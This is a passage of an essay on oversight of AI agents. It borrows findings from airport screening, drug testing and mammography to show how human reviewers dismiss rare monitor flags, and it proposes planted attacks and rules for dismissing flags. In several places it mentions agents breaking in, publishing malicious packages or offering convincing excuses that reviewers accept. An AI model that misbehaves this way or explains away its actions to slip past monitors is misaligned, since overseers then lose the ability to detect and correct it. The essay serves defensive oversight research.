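Scattering the extra targets seems to work as well as presenting them in a burst. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a T among Ls in displays of which 10% contained a T. Each student did 250 searches without feedback, and another 250 to which the researchers added 50 test searches with feedback. The test searches came in a single burst for about half the students. For the others, they were scattered and always contained a T. Students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary searches with both arrangements, and there was no clear difference between the two.

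False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout. But a T is easy to tell from an L, so even a much more lenient criterion might have produced few false alarms.

The test cases helped people find only targets similar to the planted ones. When people searched for both a T and an O, the improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the test cases. Eye tracking suggested that the test cases drew people's attention to items that looked like the planted targets, without making them inspect more items or accept weaker evidence. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

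Wolfe's 2007 experiments had already produced a similar result. People found a rarer tool more easily when they were frequently shown another kind of tool, but showing them a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting transcripts of agents deleting files may therefore do little to help reviewers notice an agent publishing a malicious package.

False alarms become a serious problem when targets are ambiguous. Chen and Howe compared a standard Australian screening procedure, in which two people read every image, with a procedure in which one person read each image and used the time saved to read test images. Every test image contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. Participants knew why the test images were there. In the more realistic of two experiments, the targets were fuzzy discs that looked like tumours,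 and similar discs with sharp edges were harmless. The test images probably increased the share of targets found, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve.

Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in clinics. The participants were mostly students, and only 14 people did the initial reading, but the rise in false alarms was far too large to be due to chance. A strange command in an agent's transcript is probably more like a fuzzy disc than a letter T, so AI companies should expect some increase in false alarms too.

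### Fictional threats in real luggage

Many airports routinely use seeded test cases. In threat image projection, a system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff examine the bag further. Airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. European Union rules require more training for screeners who find too few of the fictional threats.

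Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images of fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who found more of the fictional threats also did better on the covert tests, with the odds of passing rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their projection score. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, while their average projection score rose to around 90%. The score is therefore useful for comparing screeners, but it overstates how many real threats they would find.

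Some of the rise may have come from screeners' familiarity with the images. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 fictional threats, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. Screeners may also have become more skilled, and the data are not enough to separate the two explanations. As scores approached the maximum, they became less useful for telling screeners apart. In the first half-year, 93 projected threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. In the last half-year, the same reliability required 189 projected threats per screener.

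The study does not show whether projecting threats makes screeners better at finding real ones, because it had no comparison group that worked without projected threats. The results from Becker and colleagues give some reason to expect a benefit for similar items. The airport's system also did not record false alarms separately from bags that screeners had correctly rejected for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. A screener could therefore have improved their score just by pressing the button more often.

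### Changing the question

Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. That question is impractical by itself because people have to pick something even when there is no target. When other researchers added a second question, whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back. Someone reviewing an AI's transcript could similarly name the most suspicious line before judging whether that line is a real problem. This should make them look harder, but these results suggest it would not stop them from wrongly dismissing the line.

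A reviewer can also give a probability, which preserves doubts that a yes or no would hide. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* with 290 people on DiagnosUs, where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Participants judged whether white blood cells were blast cells. Two-thirds of the images stood in for real work, so participants got no feedback on them, and 20% of them showed blast cells. The other third were seeded test cases, and participants learned the right answer after each one.

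Epping and colleagues divided the participants into four groups of 67 to 75. Blast cells appeared in 20% of the test cases for two groups and in 50% for the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other used a slider to give a probability.

When 20% of the test cases showed blast cells, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blast cells in the work images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells, whichever way they answered. When 50% of the test cases showed blast cells, individuals missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. The work images were the same in both conditions, so the test cases had changed how people judged them, even though the overall prevalence of blast cells rose only from 20% to 30%.

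### Correcting probabilities

People's probabilities can be consistently too low or too high. Epping and colleagues corrected them using the test cases, whose answers they knew. If p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one, then

ln(f/(1 − f)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

The formula works on the logarithm of the odds. A positive b raises every probability, and an a above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%. For example, if a is 1 and b is 1.4, a stated probability of 30% becomes about 63%. The researchers chose the values of a and b that best fitted the known answers.

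They applied the correction to individuals, and then also to the average answer of nine randomly chosen people. They counted any probability above 50% as a "yes". These are the results for work images when 20% of the test cases showed blast cells:

| Whose answer | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | About 60% | About 3% |
| Majority of nine yes/no answers | 28% | Under 3% |
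| Average of nine corrected people | About 55% | Under 3% |
| The same average, corrected again for the group | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting individuals made them miss far more blast cells but slightly reduced their total mistakes. Using the middle of each range, a typical person's mistakes fell from about 17 or 18 per 100 images to about 14. When only 20% of cells are blast cells and a person cannot distinguish them well, most doubtful cells have a less than 50% chance of being blast cells. Counting these as "no" is right if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but it causes too many misses if misses are worse. Epping and colleagues add that the correction can be unstable when each person has seen only a modest number of test cases.

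The group's average was too low for a different reason. Suppose nine people each think a cell has a 35% chance of being a blast cell, because each has seen something that raised their estimate above the 20% base rate. If they noticed partly different things, their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, but their average is still 35%. In one example from the study, roughly three-quarters of the cells with an average between 29% and 43% were blast cells. Correcting the group's average moved many of these above 50%.

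This last correction had the same effect as lowering the 50% cut-off. It left the images in the same order, from least to most suspicious, so the group became no better at telling the cells apart. A company that collects probabilities from several reviewers could therefore use seeded test cases to find a suitable cut-off, and escalate anything above it.

### When a majority vote makes things worse

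A majority vote can increase misses if each person is more likely than not to miss the problem. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students got no feedback and knew that 10% of the images showed blast cells. On average, students missed 51% of the blast cells, and majority votes by groups of seven missed even more.

If reviewers judge independently and each is right with probability p, a majority vote of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is less than p whenever p is below one half. If each reviewer misses 60% of problems, a majority vote of three misses about 65% and a majority vote of seven about 71%. If each misses 40%, a majority vote of seven misses 29%.

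Even if reviewers miss fewer than half of problems on average, most of them may miss the harder ones. If most reviewers would accept an agent's excuse for a particular break-in, adding more of them makes a majority vote to dismiss it more likely.

The mistakes can also spread to AI models. When Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the groups' answers, the classifiers showed much the same pattern of errors. Where the majority votes missed 28% of blast cells, classifiers trained on those votes missed 24%. A company that trains its monitor on reviewers' past decisions could similarly teach it to dismiss the same warning signs the reviewers did.

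No one has tested the method on anything like an AI transcript. Blast cells have a definite appearance, 20% is a high prevalence, and few companies would have nine people read every flagged transcript. But asking each reviewer for a probability would take almost no effort, and would show which warning signs reviewers were unsure about dismissing.

### Sorting the queue with AI

An AI filter can make real problems more common among the transcripts reviewers see, without adding planted cases, by removing transcripts that are probably harmless. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains a real problem, and a filter passes on 90% of those transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones. About one in 12 of the transcripts that reach a reviewer will contain a real problem. Reviewers who know this should be more willing to escalate, and they spend no time on planted cases.

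Filtering helps much less when problems are extremely rare. After Anthropic's first scan for internet access, the prevalence was about one in 1.3 million. The same filter would raise that to about one in 14,000, still far below the prevalence in any of these experiments.

Filtering also has two drawbacks. Reviewers never see the 10% of real problems that the filter discards. And the harmless transcripts that pass are likely to be the ones that look most like misbehaviour. This could lower reviewers' d′, their ability to tell real problems from harmless oddities, even as their criterion improves.

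The large Swedish mammography trial mentioned earlier used AI to decide whether each woman's images needed one reader or two. Cancer detection rose, but the AI also marked suspicious areas, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from sorting.

### Holding back the machine's prompt

People who see a machine's marks from the start tend to neglect whatever it leaves unmarked. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether showing the marks later would help. Volunteers with no medical training searched mammograms for rare cancers. When they had to search each image before seeing the marks, they missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks appeared immediately, and raised no more false alarms. Letting them choose whether to see the marks worked poorly, because they asked for them in only 34% of trials.

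An experiment by Drew and colleagues gave a similar but weaker result. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 31 students looked for a T formed by intersecting lines, and the software showed its result for an area only after a student had selected it. This helped slightly when 10% of the images contained a target, but not when 50% did. The students also did no worse on targets that the software had missed.

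Delaying the marks can make the first search less careful. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected marks to follow looked at less of the image beforehand than people who expected none. They may have been relying on the software to catch what they missed. Delay also gives people time to form an opinion and then defend it, as Nishikawa's radiologists may have done.

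An AI company could hide which line a monitor flagged until the reviewer had read the transcript and recorded a first judgement. It could not hide the fact that the transcript was flagged, since that is usually why reviewers open one. Reading the full transcript first would be too slow to do for every run lasting many hours, but a company could do it for a sample.

### Reporting how reviewers handle planted attacks

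GovAI's proposal that developers report how often reviewers escalate synthetic attacks has a precedent in airport security. The Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) collect complete data on assessments of its X-ray operators and analyse the data nationally, and the TSA agreed (GAO, 2016).

The escalation rate is hard to interpret without figures for the earlier stages, some of which GovAI also wants published. For example, if monitoring covers 95% of agent activity, the monitor flags 91% of the attacks in that activity, a later filter passes on 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of what they receive, then only 48% of all attacks are escalated. Even a small gap in coverage can matter if the most dangerous activity falls into it. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored,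 but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident.

GovAI also asks companies to report how long it takes to detect an attack, but its five recommendations do not cover the reviewers' false alarm rate, which outsiders would need to calculate d′ and the criterion.

Collecting 100 test cases would take more than a year if people read about 50 transcripts a week, as Anthropic's later figures suggest, and 3% of them were planted. Adding eight planted transcripts a week would shorten this to about three months. Even with 100 cases, if reviewers escalated 80 of them, the true escalation rate could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%.

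### Objections to planted test cases

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 projected threats. They judged that about a third had a visual flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Such faults appeared in 65% of the images of loose items in trays, compared with 8% of the images of bags. These screeners were looking for flaws, so they probably noticed more than they would at work. Planted cases can be realistic, however. Evans and colleagues planted cancers in a clinic, and none of the radiologists who read them reported recognising one.

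If a reviewer recognizes a test case but escalates it anyway, this does little direct harm, though it makes the escalation rate look better than it is. It would be much worse for a reviewer to dismiss a real attack because it looked like a test. Planting cases gives reviewers this innocent explanation, which they wouldn't otherwise have. Companies can guard against this by requiring reviewers to escalate suspected tests like any other case, and by revealing which cases were planted only afterwards.

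Even that disclosure carries a risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through projection may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fictional item. Someone investigating an escalated transcript could likewise assume it is harmless after learning that the company did not plant it.

Planted attacks may also differ from real ones in ways that nobody notices. The airport's screeners found fewer real items than fictional ones, and AI reviewers of hardware designs found planted bugs more easily than natural ones. GovAI therefore asks companies to make synthetic attacks resemble those a misaligned model might carry out. This is difficult because few real attacks are available to copy. Developers could start with their recorded incidents, including the innocent explanations that the models wrote at the time. Crude attacks without such explanations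 would test whether reviewers notice harm, but not whether they explain it away.

The objection that false alarms will rise is well founded, but how much it matters depends on the workload. If planted cases raised the false alarm rate from 7% to 20%, roughly the change that Chen and Howe found, someone reading 50 harmless transcripts a week would escalate about ten of them instead of three or four. That could be worth it to catch a break-in. With the same increase, a breast screening service would recall many more healthy women.

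Companies can limit this drawback by using separate sets of test cases for measurement and training. Epping and colleagues recommend measuring performance on a set in which problems are as rare as in real work, and choosing the prevalence of problems in the feedback cases to correct reviewers' bias. In AI review, a measurement set could not match a rate of one problem in a million. A company could still give reviewers feedback on one set of planted attacks and measure their performance on another, where attacks are much rarer and reviewers get no feedback.

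## Rules for dismissing a flag

Planted cases and feedback change how suspicious reviewers are. A company can also require evidence before a reviewer dismisses a flag as harmless, or have someone look at the flag again afterwards. Drug laboratories and breast screening programmes have done these things for decades.

### The burden of proof in drug testing

When a test result for a batch of medicine falls outside the permitted range, either the batch is bad or the test went wrong. The manufacturer has an incentive to prefer the second explanation, which is often plausible because analysts spill samples and instruments drift. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations require an investigation of every such result, and FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) recommends how to conduct it. Its main rule is that a firm should not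 blame the laboratory until an investigation has clearly established a laboratory error.

In Phase I, the analyst keeps the tested solutions, and a supervisor checks the raw data, calculations, instruments and chemicals. The supervisor should start with no assumptions about the cause and test any suspected error. For example, if an instrument may have briefly malfunctioned, they can run the same solution through it again. If they find clear evidence of an error, a retest replaces the bad result, but the firm must keep the original data. If the evidence is unclear, the investigation moves to Phase II.

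The firm's quality unit, which approves or rejects batches, then reviews how the batch was made and whether the problem has occurred before. It may order retests, often by a second analyst at least as experienced as the first. It should set the maximum number of retests in advance, because FDA inspectors have found firms repeating a test until the batch passed and then disregarding the failures. A passing retest does not cancel the failure unless someone has found an error in the original test. The firm also should not average the failure with the retests to get a passing result. If the permitted range is 90% to 110%, an original result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%, which is within the range, but the retests tend to confirm the original failure.

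When an investigation neither finds a laboratory error nor confirms the bad result, the quality unit should give that result full consideration but may still release the batch. In FDA's example, the first result is 89.5%, seven retests fall between 98.8% and 99.1%, and nobody can find a fault in the laboratory or in production. The firm might conclude that the first result was wrong, but it should then keep looking for the laboratory error it failed to detect. Managers should also watch for trends, because FDA expects laboratory errors to be fairly rare, and a firm that frequently reports them has a problem even if every report is correct.

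A rule like this could help AI reviewers more than a general instruction to be suspicious. Such an instruction mostly lowers their threshold for treating a flag as real. A required check can reduce both misses and false alarms because it produces new evidence, as looking for the software glitch did in the earlier example.

### What is known about whether the rule works

FDA's warning letters show how firms get around the rule. FDA's *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018) went to a Chinese manufacturer of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug. The company's staff had noticed an unidentified peak in their test charts where NDMA, a probable carcinogen, would be expected to appear. They took it "to be noise and investigated no further". Charts from 2012 also show at least one unidentified peak there, six years before a customer's complaint led to the discovery of NDMA in the drug.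 The company replied that NDMA was difficult to detect and that other manufacturers had found it too. FDA says further investigation might have revealed the NDMA, but does not claim that the peak was certainly NDMA.

A rule about failed tests may not cover an unidentified peak, because such a peak is not necessarily a failed test. Similarly, a rule for dismissing flags in AI review cannot help with an oddity that neither the monitor nor the reviewer has flagged.

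Firms can also satisfy the rule on paper by naming a cause that doesn't explain the failure. According to FDA's *Rhyz Analytical Labs MARCS-CMS 715298* (2025), a testing laboratory in Utah gave "unknown laboratory error" as the root cause of a failed microbiological test, and accepted the same conclusion in at least five investigations. FDA's *Tower Laboratories Ltd. MARCS-CMS 717456* (2025) describes a firm that attributed failed tests to microscopic packaging defects without showing how these could have caused the failures. FDA had criticised the firm for the same explanation in 2021. FDA told both companies to arrange an independent review of the failed results they had invalidated, covering three years of results at the Utah laboratory.

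These letters show that firms do not always follow the rule. FDA writes such letters only to firms where it has found violations, so they cannot be used to estimate how many bad batches the rule has stopped.

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry body, looked for a connection at 21 companies between how often factories invalidate failed tests and the quality of what they sell. Its *Quality Metrics Pilot Program Wave 2* (2016) found no relationship between the rate of invalidated results, as FDA defined it, and complaints or recalls. This is weak evidence about the rule because a low rate could mean that a laboratory makes few errors or that it is strict about proving them. The study also had no comparison group of factories that were free to dismiss results without evidence.

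Repeating a test also reveals less about an AI agent than about a drug. Two portions of a well-mixed solution should give the same result, so seven passing retests are good evidence that the first result was a fluke. But an agent can behave differently each time it runs. If it misbehaves in one run out of ten, seven reruns will all be clean about 48% of the time. Clean reruns, however many there are, also don't change what the agent did in the original run.

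### Asking the reviewer to look again

A reviewer who has just dismissed something can also be asked to reconsider. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites that included such a prompt, called a safety net. Radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing the AI's marks. If they called it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed them the suspicious area and prompted them to review their decision. The study included 260,739 women whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using the software.

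| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| The AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Doctors recalled the woman for further tests | 541 |
| Doctors found cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The alerts appeared for fewer than 1% of women, which probably made them easier to take seriously than the older detection software's marks.

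Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would have been missed without the safety net. Most probably would have been, although two radiologists read every mammogram and the other one might have caught some. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women. After statistical adjustment, screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalls did not increase.

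The comparison was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for mammograms that the AI had already labelled normal. The researchers corrected for this, but the correction may be incomplete. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have harmed some of the women. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, but plan to find out by following the women for two to three years.

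The extra reading took little time. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with the safety net and 30 seconds on those where the AI made no confident prediction. If the difference of 69 seconds applied to all 2,233 alerts, the extra reading would total about 43 hours, or 13 minutes for each cancer found. This leaves out the burden of recalling 337 women who turned out not to have cancer.

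Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, tried a similar safeguard later in the process. After two radiologists had read a mammogram in the usual way, an AI system could send it back for another review. These extra reviews found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 cases.

An AI company could build a similar safety net by having a second model read the transcripts that reviewers dismiss and send back the most suspicious ones. These alerts would have to stay rare and fairly accurate. If only one in 1,000 pointed to a real problem, reviewers would soon expect the second model to be wrong too.

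### What a second reader adds

In many breast screening programmes, two people read every mammogram, and a third reader or a group arbitrates when they disagree. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) examines a year of data on 805,206 women in England. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration reduced this to 4.08%. The programme found 7,055 cancers, 627 of which only the second reader had detected. Two readers with arbitration therefore found more cancers and recalled fewer women than the first reader would have alone.

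That took about 1,280 second readings for each additional cancer. At 30 seconds a reading, this is nearly 11 hours per cancer, far more than for the German safety net, because the second reader looks at everything. The comparison is rough, since the programmes differ and double reading also avoids some unnecessary recalls. AI might take over some of the work. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a simulation that replaced the second reader with AI cut reading time by 32% and increased detection by 17.7%. But when the researchers installed the system at 12 British sites, they had to recalibrate its threshold.

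Arbitration gives people another chance to dismiss a correct warning. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) followed 487,118 women in the Norwegian programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram and discuss it at a consensus meeting if either sees anything suspicious. Of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, 697 (23%) were in women whose mammograms one of the two radiologists had called normal. Radiologists dismissed 30,242 of the roughly 50,000 examinations discussed at consensus meetings. Of the women whose examinations were dismissed, 117 were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening and another 277 at that screening.

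Some of these 394 cancers will have started later or in a different place, so not all of them were wrongly dismissed at the meeting. If the dismissed women had been at the same risk as women whose mammograms both radiologists called normal, about 160 of them would have had cancer by the end of the next screening. The additional 230 or so cancers suggest that the original suspicion was often informative, although the dismissed women may also have been at higher risk for other reasons.

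The number of arbitrations needed to find one cancer varies widely. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports an audit of a British unit that discussed 815 women, recalled 312 and found 40 cancers, or one for every 20 women discussed. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports 128 cancers from 5,635 arbitrations at another British unit, or one for every 44. In AI review, such discussions would be easier to justify if they found even one break-in in several hundred cases.

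### When reviewers dismiss the same cases

A second review helps much less if both reviewers are fooled by the same things. Suppose a monitor flags 100 real problems and each reviewer dismisses 30 of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer will also dismiss 9 of the 30 that the first dismissed. A third would reduce the number missed by everyone to about 3.

Now suppose that everyone dismisses 20 of the 30 problems, perhaps because the agent gave a convincing excuse. Each reviewer also dismisses 10 of the other 80, or 12.5%. A second reviewer will dismiss all of those 20 and about one of the first reviewer's other 10, leaving about 21 problems that both dismiss. With a third reviewer, about 20 would still be dismissed by everyone. Adding reviewers is then mostly a waste of time, and the company needs a different kind of evidence, such as a check of whether the excuse is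 true.

The Norwegian figures suggest that radiologists' misses overlap in this way. If each radiologist independently finds a share s of the cancers, both find s² of them and only one finds 2s(1 − s). Both found 2,327 cancers and only one found 697, which implies that s is about 87% and that both should have missed only about 50. Yet 735 women developed cancer before the next screening after both radiologists had called their mammograms normal. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20% to 25% of such cancers were visible on earlier mammograms, which would be about 150 to 180 here. Those reviewers knew about the later cancer, so hindsight inflated the percentage. But the 735 cases exclude cancers found at the next screening, some of which were probably visible earlier too.

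### Hiding the first verdict

Second reviewers may also repeat a mistake because they have seen the first reviewer's verdict. Haddad and colleagues blame this for the later failures to report the dental crown in a patient's airway, and think a reminder about the bias would have prevented them. Hiding the earlier verdict seems safer than relying on people to resist it.

English screening centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending for the first time, second readers agreed about 75% of the time if they could see that decision and 70% if they could not. When the first reader had called the mammogram normal, second readers wanted to recall 2.3% of women either way. Hiding the decision made no clear difference to how many cancers the centres found. The centres were not assigned at random, so other differences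 between them may have affected these results.

Klompenhouwer and colleagues found a larger benefit in a Dutch programme. Screening detected 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 76% when they could. The programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so a second reader swayed by the first could directly cause a miss.

The English results may understate how much a dismissal would influence someone reviewing AI transcripts. Nearly every mammogram is normal, so learning that a colleague called one normal adds little. But a dismissed transcript comes with a reason, such as "mock email service", which gives the next reviewer a ready-made explanation.

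Background information can influence experts too. In 2006, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match years earlier, but said that the prints came from a well-known mistaken identification. Three examiners said that the prints did not match, and one could not decide. Five people are too few to estimate how common this is, but the experiment shows that a misleading story can reverse an expert's judgment of the same evidence.

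Forensic scientists have proposed a procedure called sequential unmasking to keep examiners' expectations from biasing their judgments. The examiner analyses the evidence from the crime scene and records a judgment before seeing the suspect's sample, and learns other details of the case only when they are needed. Any later change to the judgment is also recorded.

An AI company could adapt this by first showing the second reviewer only the agent's instructions, its actions and their results. The second reviewer would record a judgment, then see the agent's reasoning, and then the first reviewer's explanation. Withholding the reasoning altogether would be a mistake, since Anthropic's monitor needed it to catch the research model.

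### A protocol for AI review

A company could combine these remedies, starting with a rule that reviewers may dismiss a flag only if they name an ordinary cause that could explain the warning sign, check that the cause was present, and record what they found. A reviewer could dismiss a flag with "mock email service, found in the exercise's configuration", but not with "probably the test set-up". Anthropic is tightening its own criteria for dismissing flags on training environments, but has not described the new ones.

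If the check fails or is impossible, the reviewer would mark the flag "unresolved". Reviewers then don't have to choose between making an accusation and accepting an unsupported excuse, but they could use this verdict to put off difficult cases. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a maker of sterile drugs that had received more than 90 complaints about problems such as cracked vials since December 2023. Many of the investigations ended without finding a cause. Each unresolved flag therefore needs a named person, a deadline, and a default precaution, such as restricting the agent's access in the meantime.

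Another reviewer would then re-examine a random sample of dismissals without seeing the first verdict. The company should mix in some escalated transcripts, or the second reviewer will know that a colleague dismissed every one. When real problems are very rare, the sample will seldom contain any, but it will still show how often reviewers skipped the required check. If they skipped it in 10% of dismissals, a sample of 100 would probably include about ten examples. The company could plant attacks to measure how many real problems still get through. Like PRAIM's safety net, a second model could also read every dismissal and return the few it rates most suspicious.

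Finally, the company would pool dismissals that share an explanation and compare their number with a separate record of how often that cause occurred. In the earlier glitch example, a reviewer who never checked would have blamed the glitch for 2,080 anomalies, although it was present in only 2,000 records. Comparing the two totals would show that 80 dismissals were wrong, but not which ones. Pooling would also have exposed the packaging explanation that Tower reused for years. Watching for repetition has some indirect support, because ISPE identified the rate at which the same manufacturing problems recur as a possible predictor of complaints and recalls.

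To estimate the time these rules take, suppose a reviewer reads 50 flagged transcripts a week at 15 minutes each, or 12.5 hours, and wants to dismiss 45. Suppose also a check takes five minutes and leaves five flags unresolved, each needing another hour. The second reviewer rereads eight of the remaining 40 dismissals, and the second model returns two. All these times are guesses. In the table, "tested" means researchers have measured the method's effect on missed problems in mammography, and "borrowed" means another field uses the method without such a measurement.

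| Part | Status | Extra time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Named and checked cause | Borrowed from drug testing | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| "Unresolved" verdict | Borrowed from drug testing | 5 hours |
| Second review of a sample | Tested on whole caseloads; untested on samples of dismissals | 2 hours |
| Hidden first verdict | Tested, with mixed results | Almost none |
| Prompted second look | Tested, but without random assignment | 30 minutes |
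| Pooled explanations | Untested | 1 hour |

The protocol would add 12 hours and 15 minutes a week, nearly doubling the work. Whether that is reasonable depends on how many flags are real. Suppose reviewers would otherwise dismiss 30% of real problems and the protocol cuts that to 15%. If one flag in 100 is real, preventing each miss would take about 160 hours. If one in 1,000 is real, it would take about 1,600 hours, or most of a person's working year. A company might accept that much work to catch a break-in, but it could reserve the full protocol for flags that would be serious if real and let reviewers dismiss minor ones as they do now.
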